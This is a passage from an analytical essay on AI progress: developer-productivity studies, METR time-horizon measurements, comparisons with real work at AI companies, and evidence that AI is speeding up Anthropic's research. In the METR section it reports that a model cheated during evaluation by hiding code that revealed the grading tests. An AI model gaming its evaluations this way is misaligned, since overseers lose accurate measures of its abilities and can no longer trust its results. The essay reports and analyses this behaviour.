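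Outside the AI companies, the most careful studies of augmentation are about programming. In an early and much-quoted study, run from February to June 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers had chosen from their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster, according to Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

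That result describes skilled people using early 2025 tools on code they knew well, and it is now out of date. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures too low, partly because developers who valued AI most were less likely to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they refused to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It is also unclear how many hours to count when a developer does something else while an agent works.

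The refusals suggest that developers had come to depend on AI, but the 2025 trial is a reason not to take their word for how much it helps. METR is now considering other designs, such as shorter, better-paid experiments and analysis of records from real work.

Records from one company suggest a large effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output within a year. The measure was pull requests, sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review. Active developers averaged 21.2 per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

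Because developers chose when to start using AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising as the developer used it more. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

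Reviewing became the bottleneck. The firm produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviews also became less thorough. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and still approved about half without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, but under 30% of those from contributors the study classes as operating fleets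 of agents. In early 2024, before agents were common, these contributors already had a lower review rate of about 50%, so agents explain only part of the gap.

AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write by much more than the amount of software they finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Using all the types of tool together raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but projects by 50% and releases (finished versions that users can install) by only 30%.

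Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do in the later stages, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, and at a high elasticity it can replace that effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, if human effort stays constant and AI multiplies the amount of code by x, final output grows by a factor of

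(½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. With 2.8 times as much code, final output grows by 24%, close to the measured rise in releases. With unlimited code, it grows by only 26%. Developers could increase output further by moving the time they save to the later stages, but these figures suggest that they have moved little of it.

Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them. The study covers public code, not the software that firms write for themselves, which already has users waiting for it.

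### How long the phase could last

The phase ends for a job when AI can do the last essential task so well that a person adds less value than they cost. The phase can last a long time if one of the job's tasks is much harder for AI than the rest.

Review was that kind of bottleneck at the firm that He and colleagues studied, but within months AI took over much of the work. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer expects the same to happen elsewhere as AI improves, except where the work depends on technical or institutional knowledge.

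OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how fast agents are improving at AI research. Their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which means the odds of success grew by a factor of almost 2.9. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would succeed on 95% of such tasks by mid-2028. On inference code, where they start from 25%, they would reach 95% in early 2029. But these are short tasks that a person has already chosen and described, so people might still be needed to choose them. OpenAI's own goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

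The period in which AI augments people could end abruptly, even if AI improves smoothly. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) modelled work as a series of steps and found that small improvements in AI can bring disproportionate gains, because AI can run neighbouring steps as a single chain. Suppose preparing a report takes five steps, and AI can do all but the third. A person has to understand what AI did in the first two steps, do the third, and prepare the material for the last two. Once AI can do the third step, the person only has to check the finished report.

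Amodei expects automating the last part of the work to matter a great deal in programming. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* quotes him describing a spectrum that begins with engineers managing AI and ends with 90% less demand for software engineers, which he thinks will happen. The article agrees with him that going from 90% to 100% of code written by AI brings a large gain. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up is limited to tenfold while people still do a tenth of the work, and automating that tenth removes the limit.

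Amodei cites chess as a precedent for a brief period of augmentation. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Kasparov later promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. In 2005 the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, working with chess programs, beat Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer, with two wins and a draw over several months. Amodei says that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking a computer's moves could still beat a computer alone, but that machines have since surpassed such teams. If he is right, people could still improve a computer's play for about a decade after Deep Blue's victory.

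Chess is a good comparison for single tasks with a clear result. Even after AI beats the best person at such a task, people may still improve its work by catching its mistakes. This phase ends when AI makes so few mistakes that people who overrule it are usually wrong. Chess players could measure this by counting wins, but a hospital would need to follow many patients for years to learn whether its doctors still improved on AI's diagnoses.

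Chess is a poor guide to whole jobs. A chess player has one task, complete information and rules that never change, while a lawyer has many tasks and clients who leave out important facts. These differences suggest that the augmentation phase will last longer in most professions than it did in chess. However, AI agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks in seven months, and progress that fast suggests a shorter phase. Amodei expects AI to disrupt entry-level white-collar work within a few years, which is plausible for jobs made up mostly of short tasks that someone else assigns and checks. Chess and the programming studies provide little evidence about jobs that depend on long experience of one organisation.

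### Augmentation as a lasting choice

Augmentation could also last because people choose it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, modelled AI that makes workers better at their tasks without taking any over. In their model, productivity depends heavily on tasks that too few people can do, so the economy's gains from AI depend partly on education and training.

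Developers and employers can often choose whether AI assists workers or replaces them. A company could design software that points out suspicious areas on medical scans to a radiologist, or software that sends a finished report straight to the patient's doctor. Gans adds that a hospital whose AI reads scans could have one clinician both consult with doctors and oversee the AI, or divide those jobs between two specialists.

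Until human-level AI arrives, employers have a practical reason to choose augmentation: they need people for the tasks AI can't do. Afterwards, AI could do the human part of nearly any intellectual job. If it also cost less than a person, people would keep that part only where a law required a person or an employer or customer preferred one. Professional chess players, for example, still have careers because audiences want to watch people compete, even though a cheap program can beat all of them.

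Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became technically possible. But employing everyone who now works in offices would take a great many of them.

Employers will find it hard to keep a person in the process where competitors can save money by removing theirs. The firm that He and colleagues studied set out to make its engineers more productive, but within months it moved much of their reviewing to AI because people couldn't keep up with the volume of code. A law requiring human approval would bind the firm's competitors too, and could last as long as voters supported it. But people could meet that requirement without exercising judgement, since reviewers at the firm were already approving about half of all changes without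 comment.

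## Whether test results carry over to real work

How long employers will need people depends partly on how much work AI can complete reliably on its own. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which several of the earliest forecasts extrapolate. METR derives it from tasks that a computer can mark, so its value for forecasting depends on whether AI does as well on work that is harder to check.

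### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who complete it. If three people complete a task in one, two and four hours, its length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

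The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the AI succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as h and 20% of tasks four times as long as h. An AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then have an 80% horizon of two hours.

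The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long AI can work unsupervised. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Its chance of success can also differ widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, rather than a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

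An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of someone's job. METR times people who have never seen the project before, so an employee who knows it well might finish the same task much sooner. Almost all the tasks involve software, and each has clear instructions and a definite test of success. AI performed substantially worse when METR judged its work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In a related study from March 2026, summarised in METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

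In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes from problems like these that the time horizon reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace office workers. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that none involves cooperating or competing with others and very few penalize a single mistake. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to treat an eight-hour horizon as a day's work in an ordinary job. But they don't account for the progress, because recent models complete tasks that earlier models failed, regardless of whom METR timed.

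### The November 2026 results

By the spring of 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tests to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the estimate for one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, ranged from 5 to 66 hours. That thirteenfold range is equivalent to about a year of progress at the current pace.

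Cheating made the results even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR responded with harder tasks and published the results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks, all of which have checkable answers.

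The human times behind that figure are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If every estimate is double the true time, the best horizon would be 13.5 hours, but the doubling time wouldn't change. If the estimates are most inflated for the longest tasks, METR has also overestimated how fast the horizon is growing.

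In March 2025, METR reported a much slower trend, with horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate they grow about 3.3-fold a year, compared with tenfold at the November rate. The faster pace began before November, however. Early in 2026, METR revised its tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two.

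The choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent acceleration. With METR's earlier tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Revising the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

Early in the year, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's latest figures show no clear slowdown yet. But those figures come from the kind of work in which AI has improved fastest. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed an acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

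AI did much worse in METR's tests of work that needs judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at rating the quality of philosophical arguments.

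AI is improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the evaluations designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar"; a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends in hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore may not apply to such work.

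### From 27 hours to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly 74 times METR's latest figure, so the horizon would have to double about 6.2 times (log₂ 74) to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until about September 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 43 months, until mid-2030.

These dates are for a 50% success rate. Daniel Kokotajlo sets a stricter requirement for an Automated Coder, a year-long horizon at 80% success. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, meeting his requirement takes two more doublings, which would move the earlier date to the spring of 2029.

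Nobody knows whether a one-year horizon would be enough for human-level AI, because no one has yet seen whether a company could do without its staff once AI reached a particular horizon. Kokotajlo's earlier threshold of three years would add about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the current pace, so the choice of threshold matters fairly little as long as progress stays fast.

A bigger problem is that some jobs are difficult for reasons other than the length of their tasks. A call-centre worker may never spend more than an hour on one customer, but still relies on what they have learned over a year in the job. Other jobs may consist entirely of short tasks that AI can do long before it can complete tasks that take a person a year.

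The trend also doesn't give a date for AGI. If people eventually succeeded at every task, a system that did at least as well as they did on tasks of every length would have no finite 50% horizon. Steady doublings can't produce an infinite horizon, although they can produce one so long that the difference no longer matters. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made the same criticism in 2025 of people who had taken METR's first results to mean that AGI would arrive within five years.

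### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, compares the benchmark trend with how AI performs on work at the companies that build it. OpenAI and Google have both published agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths that their own staff gave them. From these rates, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

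Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. In METR's data, a five-point increase on the index has been associated with roughly a doubling of the 80% time horizon. His benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the company's internal figure, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times its internal figure. He finds that the scenario in *AI 2027* overstated the length of task that AI can do at work by a factor of more than 100.

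The conversion seems reasonable. If β is 1, METR's 27-hour horizon implies an 80% horizon of just under seven hours, which falls between Naam's two estimates. So most of the gap must come from differences between the benchmark's tasks and the companies' work, or from how each measures time.

Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure in AI's favour before making the comparison. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and sometimes the agents' tools break. OpenAI's data count these cases as failures, although a better model might not have done any better. Naam allowed for them by raising the success rate, so his 16 minutes is longer than the unadjusted figure. He says the size of the adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions.

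The adjustment matters because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with ability. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. An agent must then complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks. Even a large improvement in the model would raise the 80% horizon only a little until people gave the model clearer instructions and better tools.

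Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* predicted. Faisal reports that, by Naam's figures, the gap with *AI 2027* has roughly tripled since June. Google published data for only one period, so the evidence of slower growth comes from a few months of OpenAI data.

Part of the gap in task length arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while the companies estimate times for work their own experts normally do. Naam acknowledges that METR expected experts to be up to ten times faster. If they are ten times faster, the remaining gap is a factor of about three to four. Redwood Research estimates that the horizon for randomly chosen work at AI companies is a half to a third of METR's, which implies a gap of two to three, though at a 50% success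 rate.

The companies' data also depend on which tasks people choose to delegate. The success rate is too high for work in general if researchers give agents only the tasks they expect them to do well, and too low if researchers do the easy parts themselves and delegate whatever is tedious or has already gone wrong. People probably delegate harder tasks once the easy ones work reliably, which would make progress look slower than it is.

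Forecasts depend far more on whether the gap stays the same than on how large it is today. The table extends the earlier calculation to a working year and shows what would happen if the 50% horizon on real work were also 33 times shorter.

| Doubling time | Date if 27 hours holds for real work | Date if the horizon is 33 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 7 months | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |
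| 12 months | Early 2033 | Early 2038 |

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real work improves as fast as the benchmark, the gap delays the date by only a year and a half. If the horizon on real work doubles once a year, the date moves to 2038. Naam similarly notes that exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, which is why he puts so much weight on the slower growth.

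OpenAI's success rates provide a rough check on that growth. Its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of the tasks they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months.

Fitting METR's type of curve to the results for the two task lengths in each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These 80% estimates are far outside the range of the data, so their exact values mean little, but they are consistent with Naam's claim that AI's reliability on real work has improved slowly. On METR's own tasks, however, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

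If this difference is real, AI could become much more useful to people who check its work, long before it is reliable enough for firms to stop checking. Naam's data therefore fit a longer augmentation phase, but they cover only a few months of growth at one company, which is not enough to estimate how much longer.

### What the mathematical proofs add

The case against Naam is strongest in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Several AI companies produced other major proofs that autumn, which few forecasters had foreseen.

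A model can score high on a benchmark because it saw similar problems in training, but that can't explain a proof nobody had found before. The autumn's results show that training on checkable problems can produce new discoveries, including some that the best human experts had tried and failed to make. They also make it hard to argue that AI is good only at short tasks with known answers.

Finding such a proof also takes some judgement. The checker confirms that a completed step follows from earlier ones, but it can't determine whether an unfinished approach will lead to the theorem, so someone has to decide which approach deserves more effort. If AI made many of those decisions, it has some research taste, at least in mathematics.

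A reliable checker makes an unreliable problem-solver much more useful. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. After 500 attempts, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) that at least one has worked, and the checker will find it. Now suppose an AI writes 500 plans for a city's new hospital, and five are excellent. If the city can't recognise those five, its chance of choosing one of them is little better than 1%.

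Mathematicians had also chosen the problem and stated it precisely long before AI existed, so the proof provides little evidence about whether AI can decide what is worth proving. It also doesn't show what Claude could have done without Alpoge.

The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. A computer can check a proof and measure its length, but people who understand the shorter proof still have to decide whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

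Some AI research produces results that are easy to check, like a proof. Anyone can measure whether a change makes a model train faster, so many agents can try changes and keep the ones that work. Results in other parts are hard to check, like the hospital plan. One such part is designing evaluations, where METR found AI still weak. The proofs are therefore evidence that AI could soon automate the measurable part of AI research, but much weaker evidence that it could automate the rest, or professions in which most results are hard to check.

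### Measurements that would settle it

The simplest way to find out whether AI is improving as fast at real work as on benchmarks is to test every new model on the same real tasks. A company could take a random sample of what its staff did in one month, including work that nobody gave to AI, and run each new model on it. Changes in what people delegate would then no longer affect the trend. If the company also timed both its own experts and skilled outsiders on some of the tasks, it could measure how much of Naam's gap comes from whose times are used.

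Such a study should report time horizons at 80% and 95% success as well as 50%, since employers who want to remove human checks need high reliability. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to time accurately. A company that already has records of thousands of short tasks could do this more easily than METR.

Tests need to measure cost too. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus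 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

Newer models have since overtaken those used in the trial, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would still show whether AI keeps finding improvements after the easy ones run out, which a time horizon can't show. However, the contest has a clear score, so it wouldn't test judgement.

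To test AI's research taste, researchers could ask AI and experienced people to choose among the same proposed experiments, then run all of them and compare the results. AI research suits this test because many experiments finish within days or weeks. If AI's choices led to better results than the best researchers' choices did, it would have the research taste that the AI Futures Project's forecast requires. METR could make its evaluation-design test more informative by mixing AI's designs with people's, hiding who wrote which, and recording which ones its staff were still using six months later.

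Outsiders should run at least some of these tests. In September METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten working days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such evaluations can reveal a good deal about a new model, but tracking the same real tasks from one model to the next would require years of access.

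## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Extending a benchmark trend gives the right date only if the pace of progress stays the same. The pace will rise if each new AI model speeds up work on the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If the effect is strong enough, the time between AI that assists researchers and AI that outdoes experts at nearly everything could shrink from years to months. The process can begin while people still do much of the work, though some writers use the term only for AI that builds its successor without human help.

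Suppose a company now makes two years of ordinary progress in one year. Rodriguez imagines the next two years of progress taking six months, the two after that taking three months, and the two after that taking six weeks. The company would make eight years of progress in 22.5 months. If it stayed at twice the old pace, that would take four years.

### The condition for acceleration

Progress accelerates if each gain in capability increases research output by a larger factor than it increases the research needed for the next gain. Suppose doubling capability multiplies research output by a, and the next doubling requires b times as much research as the last. The next doubling then takes b/a times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

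| Research output after each doubling (a) | Research needed for the next doubling (b) | Length of four doublings in a row, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.5 times as much | 2 times as much | 6, 8, 10.7, 14.2 |

Experts disagree widely about which row is closest to the truth. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, some expect better software alone to produce several years of progress in one. Others expect AI to speed up research for a while, until new algorithms become too hard to find or computing power runs short. Past data can't settle this, because nobody knows how fast software has been improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by a factor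 of nearly ten.

A company could also speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. If it stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks ending on 29 October, METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data and did not give METR unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

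METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

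The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing among reasonable ways to analyse the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that including other developers' models cut the figure to 1.4. Most versions of the analysis gave about 2. METR judges overall that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, although METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

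METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it in late 2025, but METR doubts that they could have sustained it for so long. METR tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would make its share of the 0.9 increase 0.72. Adding this to the baseline of 1 gives the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7, after rounding.

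Some of the evidence for AI's role is public. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in January, and collaborates on about 90% of employees' work (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI helping researchers, with little so far from AI working alone.

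METR's full report was about 100 pages long before the redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a safety reason. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

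Anthropic had earlier reported less acceleration than METR found, even though a company preparing to sell shares might want to look fast. In August it said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's estimate using the company's private data was 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's view that the August document understated the acceleration overall. The difference matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI doubles the pace of its progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic has since said in a securities filing that it has crossed it.

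### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a formula to estimate how much the wait for experiments holds back faster researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it too. The pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here means the work of people and AI combined. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI help or to lose all of it and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking and meetings.

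If AI multiplies effective labour by four and research compute stays on its old trend, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make it about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), well above the 1.9 that METR measured.

Part of the difference is that METR measured overall progress, which depends on training compute as well as software. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, a twelvefold gain in labour that made software progress 3.9 times as fast would make overall progress (3.9 + 1)/2, or about 2.5, times as fast. A fourfold gain would make it about 1.6 times as fast. Both results lie within METR's confidence interval, so the benchmark data are consistent with AI having made researchers either four or twelve times as productive.

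Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubled pace to the increase in labour it would require. She estimates that software progress must be about two to three times as fast as before. She treats labour and compute as equally important, so labour must grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because a year of faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. This is close to the staff's figure, although Cotra calls it very uncertain.

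The staff's figure does little to confirm the calculation. METR considers it very weak evidence, because employees answered quick polls on Slack, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. People may also confuse speed with value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speedup of three times, but said AI had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. When AI lets someone run six analyses in the time two used to take, the four extra ones are usually less useful than the two they would have run anyway.

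Anthropic's records of code have a similar weakness. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the extra code implied for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled research productivity in every mathematical model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagree.

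If the true gain were only twofold, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula. A speedup that small would leave much of METR's result unexplained.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

The missing factor could be research compute, which Tadepalli thinks Anthropic increased as AI made its researchers more productive. Under the formula, the pace of software progress doubles when labour and compute both double, but labour alone would have to grow 3.5-fold to have the same effect. AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration, since multiplying METR's 80% by the exponent for labour gives 44%.

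METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this argument, because a company can expand its experiments without spending more on final training runs. However, Tadepalli infers this expansion from Anthropic's incentives, and the public report doesn't show whether it happened. Even if it did, AI would still be an indirect cause if the company bought the extra machines because AI had made them more useful. His argument matters for forecasting mainly because a feedback loop that needs more chips at every step can go no faster than the company can obtain them.

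Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A company that has fallen behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and its progress will slow once it catches up. METR lists an unusually slow start as one reason its estimate might be too high. For example, if the normal pace before October 2025 was 20 points a year and Anthropic managed only 15, its recent 29 points a year would be a speed-up of about 1.45, and the rest of the increase would come from catching up. The figure of 1.4 for all developers' models fits this explanation, though METR says that Anthropic's models may instead have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced that the acceleration was real.

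The apparent acceleration could also be a one-off jump. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos in a much larger run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a sudden gain. After allowing for the jump, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay also fitted a jump at Mythos and found a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The acceleration is smaller in both analyses but doesn't disappear. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark graph was only the part Anthropic left in. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

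In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson lists further explanations that critics have offered. Anthropic may have moved training compute towards reinforcement learning, which could speed up progress on the index for a while without any growth in total compute. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Critics who look at spending conclude that each gain now takes more money and hardware than the last, which is nearly the opposite of METR's conclusion. A company can double its pace by spending more for a while if investors pay for it, but not indefinitely.

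METR accepts that the index covers mainly well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest that gains on such tasks carry over poorly to ordinary research work. Only ability at real research speeds up development of the next model, so if that ability is growing more slowly than benchmark scores, the feedback loop is weaker than the scores imply.

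The index could also miss some progress. METR notes that its growth has sometimes understated real-world effects, and Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI's scores have not risen much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous problems. Some growth rates at Anthropic had also risen further by the time METR finished, so the year's average may be below the current pace. A speed-up of well over 2 is therefore as hard to rule out as one of 1.4.

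### What could stop the feedback loop

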